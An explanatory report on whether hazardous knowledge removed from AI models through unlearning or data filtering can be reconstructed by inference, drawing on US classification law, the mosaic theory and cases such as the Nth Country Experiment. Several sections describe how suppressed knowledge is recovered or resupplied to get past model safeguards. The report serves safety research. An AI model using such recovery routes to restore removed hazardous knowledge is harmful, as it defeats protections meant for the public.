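# Can hazardous knowledge removed from an AI model be reconstructed from what the model still knows?

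## What it means to remove knowledge from a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, and a small part of that text could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Developers can try to produce a model that lacks this narrow body of dangerous facts and skills but still knows ordinary biology, chemistry and programming. In this report, the target knowledge is what developers want to remove, and the retained knowledge is what they want to keep.

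A person who knows enough of the surrounding science can often work out a fact they were never told, and language models can do some of this too. A developer might therefore delete a fact from a model but leave everything needed to infer it. Governments had the same problem with classified documents, and database designers had it with confidential records, long before language models existed.

Most safeguards on current chatbots leave hazardous knowledge in the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they run classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic acknowledges in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (2026) that these safeguards do not change what the model has stored, and that a determined attacker may get past them. If the knowledge has really been removed, even an attacker who defeats every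 refusal cannot get it from the model.

### Where a model keeps a fact

A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. These start out random. During training, software has the model predict the next word in a stretch of text, then adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". No one wrote that fact into a particular place, and the model would retain it even if the developer deleted the training text. Experiments with invented facts, which *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises, suggest that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with eight billion weights, which is small by current standards, could hold about two gigabytes of facts.

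*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists and legal scholars, starts from the point that nobody can cleanly find and delete one contained piece of information in a model's weights. A database entry is easy to delete because it has an address, but information in the weights has no such address.

A language model passes each prompt through a stack of layers, and a common view, encouraged by some earlier research, is that particular facts sit in particular layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested this view on two open models with 32 and 36 layers. For each of 2,000 prompts per model, they searched for a minimal set of layers that could still produce the right answer. To exclude a layer when the prompt was about Merkel, for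 example, they fed it the internal values from a prompt about Bill Gates, so that it could contribute nothing about her. The answer usually needed several layers, often with gaps between them. When they extended the search deeper into the stack, they found a second, different set of layers that also gave the right answer in 80.1% of cases for one model and 82.7% for the other. They do not know whether the models use these second sets in normal operation. Still, a developer who disabled the first set could not assume that the fact was gone.

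How someone asks also matters, because different weights support the same fact in different kinds of task, according to *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026). *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. In one of the seven models it covers, switching off a single artificial neuron erased the model's recall of one person or thing and left its recall of others intact. But the effect varied across model families, and a field of expertise is much broader and less clearly defined than a single person or thing.

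### Unlearning and data filtering

Developers cannot look up a fact in a model and delete it. Unlearning instead changes a finished model's weights by training it further. The developer assembles a forget set, which is text containing the target knowledge, and a retain set, which is text representing what the model should keep. The training then pushes the model to do badly on the forget set while keeping its performance on the retain set steady. Researchers report two results, which *ConceptGuard* (2026) describes as forget quality (the extent to which the target information can no longer be retrieved) and model utility (how well everything else still works). Unlearning is attractive because it costs less than training a new model.

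In data filtering, the developer leaves certain documents or passages out of the training text so that the model never learns the target knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a typical arrangement at Anthropic, in which a classifier scores every document for harmfulness, the developer discards those above a threshold, and training starts from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold removes more dangerous text but also more ordinary science. Because the collections run to hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) combines simple rules with machine-learning classifiers. Most leading laboratories already do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Filtered models resist attempts to restore the knowledge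 better than unlearned models do, as Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER*.

With filtering, a developer who wants one version of a model for vetted virologists and another for everybody else has to train twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this. The method adds a compartment of neurons to the model for each sensitive field and arranges the training so that text from that field changes mainly that compartment, which the developer can later delete or keep. The work is preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not used it in any production model. Anthropic also says that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including filtering and compartments, separates them cleanly.

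Both approaches require someone to decide exactly what the model should forget, which is difficult. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper about the field's terminology, give the example of a request to forget the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". The request doesn't specify whether the model should also stop stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, distinguish under-forgetting, in which the target comes back when someone rephrases the question or asks it indirectly, from over-forgetting, in which the model also loses unrelated knowledge. They add that the true retain set is every fact outside the target, which no collection of text can list. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, similarly conclude from experiments with songs and books that the choice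 of forget set determines both what a method can erase and what else it damages.

### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two aims that are both called "unlearning". Removal takes the effect of certain training data out of the model's weights. Suppression keeps certain content out of its answers, whatever the weights contain. Filtering a model's output is suppression, and the further training that researchers apply to finished language models and call unlearning is mostly suppression too.

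Removal has a strict definition, inherited from the time when the main worry was personal data. Write *D* for all the training data and *F* for the forget set. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for procedures that satisfy

$$\text{Unlearn}(\text{Train}(D),\,F)\;\approx\;\text{Train}(D\setminus F)$$

The right-hand side is the model that the developer would have got by training from scratch on everything except *F*. Training involves chance, so the definition compares two probability distributions over models. The exact version requires them to be identical, and the approximate version allows a small, stated distance between them. Very little work on large language models meets this standard or even checks for it, because retraining a large model for comparison costs so much. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes three increasingly strict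 levels of removal. At the first, the model merely stops giving the answers. At the second, its internal traces of the knowledge are weaker. At the third, it behaves as if it had never seen the data, which is not yet achievable for large models.

Suppression can leave the knowledge in the model, but even removing the data completely may not prevent the unwanted output. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. Its training set included people's own holiday photographs from Disney World but no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, and the model still draws a recognisable Mickey.

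Yoon and colleagues would not count such a result as a failure. If the remaining data supports an answer, a retrained model can give it, and a correctly unlearned model should be able to as well. This rule is sensible for disputes over consent or copyright, which concern the use of particular documents. It does not help a developer worried about weapons, who does not care which document an answer came from. A model could pass the strictest test of removal and still produce the target knowledge, because the test only measures whether the deleted documents still affect the model.

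### The WMDP benchmark

Measuring the removal of hazardous knowledge requires test questions, but publishing them could spread the hazard. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) offered a way around this problem that has shaped the field since. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each question has four possible answers, so blind guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. One version of the paper counts 4,157 questions, while the conference version has 3,668.

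The benchmark's design divides knowledge into three levels. The bottom level is general knowledge, of the kind taught in any biology or computing course, which a model should keep. The top level is the hazardous knowledge itself, which the benchmark leaves out. The middle level, from which all the questions come, covers precursors of the hazardous material, components of it, and closely related topics. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model without the middle level would also lack much of the top level. They checked this with 122 biosecurity questions that they had set aside during the work as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

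Their unlearning method lowered one small model's biosecurity score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing, while its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. College biology scores changed little, but scores dropped sharply in introductory virology and computer security, the harmless subjects closest to the knowledge being removed.

Researchers still use the WMDP benchmark. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, reports results on it for a new unlearning method. Yoon and colleagues, however, classify WMDP as a measure of suppression, since it has no retrained model for comparison. In the original experiments, Li and colleagues also took whichever of the four letters the model rated most probable, so the model had no chance to work through the question. They warned that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because the model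 may be unable to combine what it knows. Conversely, a model might fail a question when it has to answer at once but reach the answer if it can reason from general knowledge that nobody removed.

### How removed knowledge comes back

Suppose a developer wants a model not to know that Ruth is Daniel's grandmother. The model may still know that Ruth is Miriam's mother and that Miriam is Daniel's mother.

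Unlearning might only hide the deleted sentence, leaving it in the weights. Recovery means bringing it out again, and current methods are vulnerable to this. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) regained at least 88% of the original accuracy after each of the common unlearning methods they tested.

Or a user might paste in a family letter that mentions Daniel's grandmother Ruth. This is resupply, and it works however thorough the removal was, because the fact comes from outside the model, in the prompt or through a search engine. The model can then reason with the fact as if it had never been removed.

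The mother of Daniel's mother is his grandmother, so the deleted fact can be inferred from the two facts the developer kept, without a hidden copy or a letter. Erasing the target sentence more thoroughly would not prevent this. The developer would have to remove one of the supporting facts too, which some researchers now call deep unlearning.

Deeb and Roger designed their study to exclude this last case. Under their definition, an unlearning method has removed an answer only if it would have produced the same weights had the true answer been different, for example if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. They restrict the definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess, and they chose test facts that nobody could infer from the others. A founding year meets that standard, but the identity of someone's grandmother does not, and neither does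 much of what a scientist knows. Bogen and colleagues raise the same problem for safety. They argue that many dangerous things can be inferred from training data that is harmless or plainly useful, and that deleting all of school chemistry to prevent this would remove far too much.

The categories can be hard to separate in practice. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model with no data about a certain person, whose user enters that person's address and age. The model infers the person's state of health by combining these details with patterns it learned from similar people, which is partly resupply and partly reconstruction. Leftover knowledge can also be mistaken for inference. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that early language models sometimes seemed to know things absent from their training data, and that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless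 documents. Researchers therefore have to rule out a copy that the filter missed before concluding that a filtered model inferred something.

Even if removal were perfect, so that the weights held no trace of the target knowledge and no user supplied it, a model might still reconstruct it. When Roland and colleagues posted their research on the discussion site LessWrong, a reader asked whether filtering still helps once models can re-derive whatever is missing. One reply argued that it does, because a user who feeds a filtered model a mass of material on the missing field has to spend computing power to do it, and the company running the model can watch for such material and step in. That is a fair answer when the user supplies the premises, but it does not cover the case of Ruth and Daniel, where the premises are already in the weights and the prompt need not contain anything suspicious.

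## How secrecy law treats harmless facts that reveal a secret together

Long before language models, government officials faced cases like Ruth and Daniel's, in which two facts that anybody may know reveal a third that the officials want to protect. American officials can respond in two ways. Under classification by compilation, they can keep a collection of items secret even though every item in it is unclassified. Under the mosaic theory, an agency can withhold a seemingly harmless item on the grounds that somebody might combine it with others. The two approaches differ in a way that matters for deciding what to remove from a model. Officials who classify a compilation have to identify the secret it reveals, but an agency relying on the mosaic theory may not have to.

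### Compilations under Executive Order 13526

The US government classifies national security information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret under rules that President Barack Obama set in *Executive Order 13,526* (2009). A separate law covers Restricted Data, a category of nuclear information. The order was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which helps run the system, issued new appeal procedures under it. In *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), ISOO's director described the order as the source of the current rules. No replacement appears to have followed.

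Section 1.7(e) of the order covers compilations. Suppose, for example, that a government treats the nesting site of a rare eagle as a matter of national security, because egg thieves would pay to know it. The only pair nests in Hollow Wood. The wardens' daily log sheets, which are public, record how many hours they spent in each of twenty woods.

The first condition for classifying a table of all these sheets is that each item in it is unclassified on its own. A thief would learn nothing useful from the sheet for 3 April, which shows two hours in Hollow Wood and five hours elsewhere.

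Together, the items must also reveal an additional association or relationship. A clerk who tabulates a year of sheets finds that wardens spend time in Hollow Wood every day from March to June and hardly any during the rest of the year, a seasonal pattern that appears in none of the other woods. That pattern links Hollow Wood to the breeding season. If the table only made hours easier to look up, the official could not classify it, however many sheets went into it.

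The association itself must then meet the order's ordinary standard for classification. An official with the proper authority must make the decision. The government must own, produce or control the information, which must also fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources or foreign relations. The official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information must not classify it, although nobody can enforce that rule in court. Basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security may not be classified.

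The last condition is that no single item already reveals the association. If a warden wrote "night watch, eagles, Hollow Wood" on the sheet for 9 May, that sheet would reveal the association by itself, and the table would add nothing. The official could then apply the ordinary rules to that sheet.

The official must also mark the classified document with a concise reason that cites at least one of the eight categories. The order lets the official omit the reason if printing it would reveal something classified, but the official must still have one and be able to state what the items reveal together.

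### Compilations and associations

Officials can also classify a link between two public facts without any compilation. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at a Department of Energy site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, explains this in *Classification of Associations of Information*, a chapter of a handbook that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts online. In the eagle example, any garden catalogue might sell nesting platforms, and Hollow Wood is on every map, but a delivery note showing that the wardens had a platform sent to Hollow Wood would reveal where the nest is. The official can withhold the note and leave the catalogue and the map public.

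Quist's real examples work the same way. A manager's name on a report's distribution list can show that people on a secret project are interested in the report's subject. Specialists who visited Manhattan Project sites often travelled under assumed names, because a visit by someone with a narrow expertise would have revealed the work being done there. Whether a fact gives anything away depends on context. The shipment of a part to a contractor's factory can be revealing if the contractor makes only one product and that product is secret, but it may reveal nothing if the factory makes many things.

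In each of these cases, one record contains the link and someone can lock it away, but a compilation has no such record. No log sheet contains anything about eagles, and the secret appears only as a pattern across the sheets. Section 1.7(e) can obscure this difference because it uses "association" for whatever a compilation reveals.

Quist thinks officials should not classify ordinary compilations at all. He makes this argument in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), a report for the Department of Energy, and in the handbook chapter of the same title. If the log sheets are public, egg thieves can collect them and make their own table. Classifying the government's copy costs money without stopping them. It also makes the classification system less credible, since everyone can see that the information is not protected.

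Quist's alternative comes from what classification officers call the keystone principle. Under this Department of Energy rule, nobody may divide classified information so that all of its components are unclassified. He compares such information to a secret photograph cut into a jigsaw puzzle. At least one key piece must be secret, or anyone could assemble the picture. So when a compilation of unclassified items seems to reveal a secret, Quist concludes that someone probably misjudged one of them as harmless earlier, and that this item should be classified. A 1959 bulletin from the Atomic Energy Commission applied this reasoning to shipping records. Each record showed a trivial quantity, but the total was sensitive, so officials had to classify enough individual records to prevent anyone from working out the total from the rest.

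To find the pieces that matter, Quist tells classifiers to assume that whoever receives the information is highly qualified in the field and knows all the related unclassified material. This is a much stricter test than whether an item looks harmless by itself.

Rules based on quantity are harder to apply. Quist cites a hypothetical in which the location of one American missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. He asks how an official should treat a list of 23, 498 or 499. Some guidance on communications equipment classified any "substantially complete" inventory without specifying whether that meant 75% of the items or 99%.

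One of Quist's arguments is weaker. He gives the release of any unclassified item a damage score of zero, and reasons that any number of zeros add up to zero. That is true only if damage adds up item by item, and people worry about compilations because it may not. The keystone principle, that keeping a conclusion secret requires withholding something needed to reach it, does not depend on this argument.

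Quist makes an exception when the compiler adds knowledge. An expert who picks the ten reliable measurements out of a thousand published ones has produced new information, and an official can judge that information on its own merits. He reads *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978) as such a case. The plaintiff wanted the unclassified titles of presidential policy studies, and the council refused because a complete list in date order would show which world events had prompted which studies. The court allowed the refusal but left open a later request for the titles in scrambled order. Quist considered but rejected a further exception for compilations that take a lot of work, because labour without expertise adds no information.

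The Department of Defense disagreed with Quist and allowed compilations to be classified in unusual circumstances. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), for example, a reporter sought the readiness ratings of all 168 major Army combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified, but the Army refused to release the full set. The trial court ordered its release, noting that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. The appeals court reversed that decision, relying heavily on sworn statements from three generals, and allowed the Army to protect the compilation. By then the Army had already rewritten its regulation to make each unit's ratings Confidential, so the individual pieces were also classified, as the keystone principle requires.

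### The mosaic theory in court

The mosaic theory also starts from the observation that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined, but lawyers use it mainly to justify withholding individual facts. Its best-known formulation comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington. Twenty-seven people and organisations who had opposed the Vietnam War sued officials of several agencies, alleging that the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted their international communications without warrants. They asked the NSA to confirm or deny the interceptions, and argued that a yes or no would reveal nothing about its methods.

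Judge Roger Robb called this argument naive. He reasoned that a foreign government that had been in touch with a plaintiff whose messages the NSA had intercepted would know that the NSA might have read the government's messages too. If it had been in touch with several plaintiffs, it could compare those whose messages the NSA had intercepted with those whose messages it had missed, and perhaps work out which circuits the agency monitored. Robb wrote that intelligence work was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger adventure. He added that courts owed the government the "utmost deference" in such matters.

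*Halkin* concerned the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit. The mosaic argument soon became important under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) too. FOIA lets anyone request government records, subject to nine exemptions, and judges can review refusals.

The Supreme Court endorsed the argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The case arose from MKULTRA, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) programme of the 1950s and 1960s that included drug experiments on people who had not consented. At least 185 researchers at 80 institutions took part. When two members of the public asked for the names of the institutions and researchers, the agency named the 59 institutions that had agreed to disclosure and withheld the names of the other 21 and all the researchers. The agency's Justice Department lawyers argued that, to protect a source, it had to withhold both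 the source's name and apparently innocuous details from which a hostile intelligence service could infer it.

The Court agreed, reasoning that someone who knew the field and learned that a certain university had done MKULTRA research could often deduce which of its scientists had been involved. That inference was specific and anyone could understand it, but the Court went further. It held that the CIA director's decisions deserved great deference because the director knew "the whole picture" and judges did not. It added that even explaining why a fact must stay secret might tell a foreign agency something useful.

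Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, agreed that the lower court had defined an intelligence source too narrowly but called the new definition "boundless". He wrote that almost anything in the CIA's files, including newspapers, road maps and telephone books, might help an observer discover where the agency gathers information. He also pointed out that the CIA had avoided the usual test under FOIA's exemption for properly classified records, which at the time required an agency to show a court that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause identifiable damage to national security. The CIA had declassified the researchers' names and relied on a different exemption, which did not require it to claim any such damage.

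The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) took up the idea in the same period. In 1982 its director, William Webster, published an article describing a "test" called Operation Mosaic. He reported that people could learn about sensitive sources and investigations by combining innocuous records released under FOIA with other releases or with what they already knew. Little about the test is public, which limits its value as evidence. The researcher Ryan Shapiro spent years requesting the records. In *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019), the appeals court found that the FBI had not adequately explained why it considered certain files irrelevant or how it knew that others had been destroyed. The court did not rule on the theory itself.

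In Shapiro's lawsuits, judges also distinguished blanket mosaic claims from case-by-case ones. The FBI had a policy of withholding all search slips and processing notes that its staff made while answering FOIA requests about investigative files in the previous 25 years. The D.C. District Court rejected that policy in 2016. The following year, Judge Randolph Moss allowed the FBI to withhold such papers case by case, where a skilled requester could use them to piece together protected information, as FOIA Advisor (2017) reported.

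### What the critics object to

Agencies relied on the mosaic theory much more after the attacks of 11 September 2001. David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, documented the change in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). Pozen accepts that the theory is essentially valid, since people do learn more from facts in combination, but he objects that agencies apply it too broadly and in ways nobody can falsify.

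*Sum of Its Parts*, a 2005 radio interview, explains the problem with the mosaic argument. An agency claims that some unknown adversary could use a document in some unknown way. The person requesting the document cannot show that no such adversary exists, and cannot examine the other pieces of the mosaic, which may themselves be secret. An agency with a weak case therefore has a reason to choose this argument. The argument also has no natural limit, because every document can be combined with something. Pozen adds that people always interpret new information in light of what they already know, so in a sense every FOIA dispute is a mosaic case, and courts should not give the metaphor special weight.

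Pozen's most egregious example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings to the press and public after the 2001 attacks, without examining what each hearing might reveal. The court accepted the closures while acknowledging that it could not see the mosaic. Pozen knew of only one FOIA case that the government had lost after making a mosaic argument, though he notes that it wins most national security cases anyway. In that case, *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter asked for summary statistics on a type of search warrant that lets the FBI delay telling the target. The government argued that adversaries could study the figures and adapt. The judge considered how that would happen, found the argument too weak and ordered the release.

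Jameel Jaffer, a civil liberties lawyer, separates two uses of the theory in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010). One is to describe how insignificant facts can become significant in combination, which hardly anyone disputes. The other is to argue for actions such as withholding a record, silencing a speaker or collecting people's private data. The description can be true even if the argument fails. As *Sims* illustrates, a university's name can reveal a researcher, but it does not follow that the CIA should be able to withhold a road map.

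The government's best reply, which the Court accepted in *Sims*, is that only the agency that holds all the pieces can tell which one would complete the picture, and that a judge who sees a single document may easily underestimate it. This is a good reason for judges to be modest, and Pozen agrees that they should defer to some extent. But the reply assumes that the agency has worked out what the pieces would reveal. An agency should have to do so even when a public explanation would be harmful, because it can explain the inference to a judge in private. The NSA did this in *Halkin*, where the trial judge read secret sworn statements and heard the agency's deputy director behind closed doors.

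### The cost of withholding too much

Secrecy rules discourage classification when the need for it is doubtful, because unnecessary secrecy also does harm. Lauren Harper argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) that overclassification prevents the public and lawmakers from finding out whether the government's actions are lawful, effective or financially responsible. Overclassification also makes real secrets harder to identify. A federal commission on secrecy complained in *Rethinking Classification* that employees of some agencies stamped whole documents "Entire Text Classified" instead of marking only the sensitive parts. Later readers had trouble telling which passages needed protection.

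Mistakes of this kind are slow to correct. When Obama signed the 2009 order, agencies were using more than two thousand classification guides, which are detailed instructions on what to mark, according to FAS. If an official adds an unnecessary rule to a guide, other people can go on classifying documents because of it for years. In August 2026, the panel that hears final appeals on declassification had more than 1,200 cases waiting. ISOO reports that over half reached the panel because an agency had missed a deadline to respond.

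The pressure to withhold information extends to unclassified material. In July 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for broad new power to keep unclassified records from the public, CBS News reported. Transparency advocates warned that this could greatly reduce scrutiny of the largest federal agency.

### Applying the two doctrines to a model

A developer who followed the compilation rule would start by naming the target knowledge. For the family in the previous section, the target is that Ruth is Daniel's grandmother. The developer would then list the retained facts that reveal it together (Ruth is Miriam's mother, and Miriam is Daniel's mother), check that neither reveals it alone, and describe the harm that revealing it would cause. If any of this were in serious doubt, the supporting facts would stay in the model. This procedure limits how much the developer removes, because every deletion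 needs a derivation that someone can write down and check. But it misses any derivation that nobody has thought of.

However, the developer could not copy the government's remedy. An official can lock up the table of wardens' hours and leave the log sheets public because the table is a separate document. A model that has learned all the sheets has no separate table to delete, and if it can reason well enough, it can produce the table on request. Deleting the delivery note would not help either, as long as the sheets indicate the same wood. The keystone principle fits this situation better than section 1.7(e) because it requires the developer to remove at least one of the supporting facts.

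Quist's advice to imagine a reader who is an expert in the field and has read everything public about it also applies almost literally to large language models. Very few people fit that description, and a large language model comes closer to it than most human adversaries do. A developer who judged each fact by whether it looked harmless to an ordinary person would therefore set the standard too low.

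However, Quist's main objection to classifying compilations is weaker when applied to AI models. Governments can rarely take back what they have published, and the 2009 order lets officials reclassify released information only if, among other conditions, they can reasonably recover it without attracting attention. A developer can remove a fact from a model even if the fact remains public. A user could still look it up and paste it into the prompt, but the model could no longer provide it unaided.

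Under the mosaic theory, the developer could delete any fact that might help somebody infer something dangerous, without having to name a target. Nearly all of chemistry and biology meets that description, so the theory would support deleting the school chemistry that Bogen and colleagues used as their example of removing too much, and it gives the developer no reason to stop at any particular point.

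The government's reply to its critics, that it has superior knowledge, would not help the developer either. A CIA director can claim to know the whole picture, but nobody has a complete list of the knowledge a model contains.

A judge in a FOIA case has to guess what an unidentified foreign analyst might deduce, but a developer can test a particular model by asking it to work out the removed knowledge from what it retains. If the model succeeds, and no hidden copy of that knowledge explains the answer, then the model inferred it, and the developer can look for the facts behind the inference. A failure is weaker evidence, because a better prompt or more time to reason might have changed the result.

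## Secrets that outsiders worked out from open sources

Governments have some experience with people working out secrets from harmless material. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked young physicists with no access to secrets to design a nuclear weapon from public literature. In 1979 a magazine writer said he had pieced together the principle of the hydrogen bomb from open sources, and the government went to court to stop him from publishing it. In 2011 government advisers wanted two influenza papers published without their methods. Leaving out the methods would have kept them from other specialists only if those specialists could not work them out themselves.

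"Working out a secret" can mean finding the correct idea, writing a usable plan, or achieving a working result. A baker trying to copy a rival's loaf might realize that the dough rises overnight, write a recipe that another baker could follow, or successfully bake the loaf. People who have the idea often never produce a plan, and a plan that looks right on paper can still fail.

### The Nth Country Experiment

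By 1960 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts worried about the "Nth country", meaning whichever came next. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory began testing how far such a country could get without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University, has published the declassified records, although government reviewers removed most of the technical content.

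The laboratory began with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything in the open literature and use unclassified computing and technical help, but they had to avoid all classified information. They could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, because the managers feared that an expert's "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" would give answers away. When the physicists wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and anonymous weapon designers calculated the outcome and sent it back, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026). A real Nth country would have had to get those results for itself.

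The laboratory had planned for the work to take one year, but it took about three. Dobson and Selden then toured government agencies to brief officials on their design, still without knowing whether it was any good. After their last briefing, James Frank, a veteran weapon designer at Livermore, finally told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. The design apparently contained enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the device. Nobody built the weapon, so the conclusion that the plan was usable rests on expert judgement.

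Outsiders mostly cannot check that judgement, because reviewers removed the report's main conclusions and bibliography. They also removed the substance of an appendix on possible security leaks the physicists had come across, at the laboratory and in print, and on what they knew about nuclear weapons beforehand. Some of what the physicists seemed to work out for themselves may therefore have come from leaks.

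The physicists also had two advantages over the Manhattan Project's scientists. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of later work on reactors, explosives and nuclear physics. A model that has lost one hazardous fact is in a similar position, because it still has the related science and its user may already know that an answer exists.

The experiment does not show that anyone could have done the same. The three physicists, whom Nautilus calls a "ragtag group" selected for their ignorance, were ignorant only of weapons. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested that they would not, because these three were in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates. But a government might have needed less than the three years they took. The physicists chose the harder of two approaches, partly because they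 found it more interesting, and acknowledged that they could have finished the other much sooner. Two reviewers of the experiment said that a real government might care more about quick results.

The laboratory estimated that a plant to produce the nuclear material would cost about $60 million to build and need several hundred staff. Nautilus concludes that access to this material, rather than scientific know-how, was the real limit, and the National Security Archive also considers it the most significant barrier. Secrecy made these physicists work for up to three years but did not stop them from producing a plan, which would have been of little use without the material.

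### *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, believed nuclear secrecy kept citizens out of a debate they ought to be having. In February 1979 he finished an article for the magazine *The Progressive* titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". The editors sent the Department of Energy a copy and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

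According to Judge Robert Warren's opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, Morland and his editors argued that the article contained only public information that any diligent person could find. The government replied that some of the information had never been published, and that it could censor even public information if someone had combined it into something dangerous. The second argument resembles the reasoning behind classification by compilation, but the government was applying it to a private citizen's article.

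Warren sided with the government. Relying partly on a sworn statement from the physicist Hans Bethe, he identified concepts in the article that he could not find in the public literature. He added that even if some of the information was public, the court had to recognise Morland's skill in telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones, asking the right questions and making "the correct educated guesses". As an example of what a capable reader can do, Warren cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

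Warren thought Morland's article was "Probably not" a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would still need a large, sophisticated industry and many resourceful scientists. He worried that a medium-sized country that learned the right concepts could avoid dead ends and get a weapon sooner. He pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the first American explosion, although the defendants considered the information relatively easy to obtain. He also reasoned that a later court could correct a mistaken restriction on the press, but nobody could undo a nuclear war. On 26 March 1979 he issued a preliminary injunction against publication.

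The injunction against *The Progressive* lasted about six months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret of the hydrogen bomb. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Parker, 2009) recounts that the Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published it. The next day, the Justice Department gave up trying to stop publication, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. An appeals court lifted the injunction, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

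Warren found Morland's article more comprehensive and accurate than anything in the public literature. The Federation of American Scientists, which had opposed publication, describes it as a broad conceptual account "with some errors". Christianson, in *U.S. v. The Progressive*, agrees that neither this article nor the others went much beyond a general description, and that they lacked the many details needed to design a weapon, let alone build one. So Morland had a mostly correct idea, but he was much further from a usable plan than the Livermore physicists were.

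Morland may also have had more help. He interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees freely, whereas Livermore had allowed only written questions, to keep experts from giving hints. The government also helped by going to court, which signalled that he had come close. Without such a signal, someone who reads an article about a secret weapon cannot easily tell whether the writer guessed correctly. A person who gets a plausible answer from a language model has the same difficulty, and a correct answer is less useful to someone who cannot tell it from the wrong ones.

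### Information that is secret from birth

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a separate law covering Restricted Data. Other information stays unclassified until an official decides otherwise, but Restricted Data includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has removed it from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". During the case, the media lawyer Goodale (1979) explained in *‘Born Classified’* that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked Morland's information. The information only had to fit the definition, and the publisher had to have the state of mind the Act requires.

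Under this rule, a person's own ideas can be classified. Livermore gave its physicists security clearances even though they were not allowed to see any secrets, because any weapon design they came up with would be classified by law.

Congress had created the category in the first Atomic Energy Act, in 1946. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, another chapter of Quist's handbook, traces the practice further back, to physicists who began withholding their own results before the United States entered the Second World War. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, started pressing his colleagues to do so in February 1939 because he feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb. By June 1940, a committee of scientists was reviewing papers on nuclear fission, circulating the sensitive ones to a few researchers and postponing their publication.

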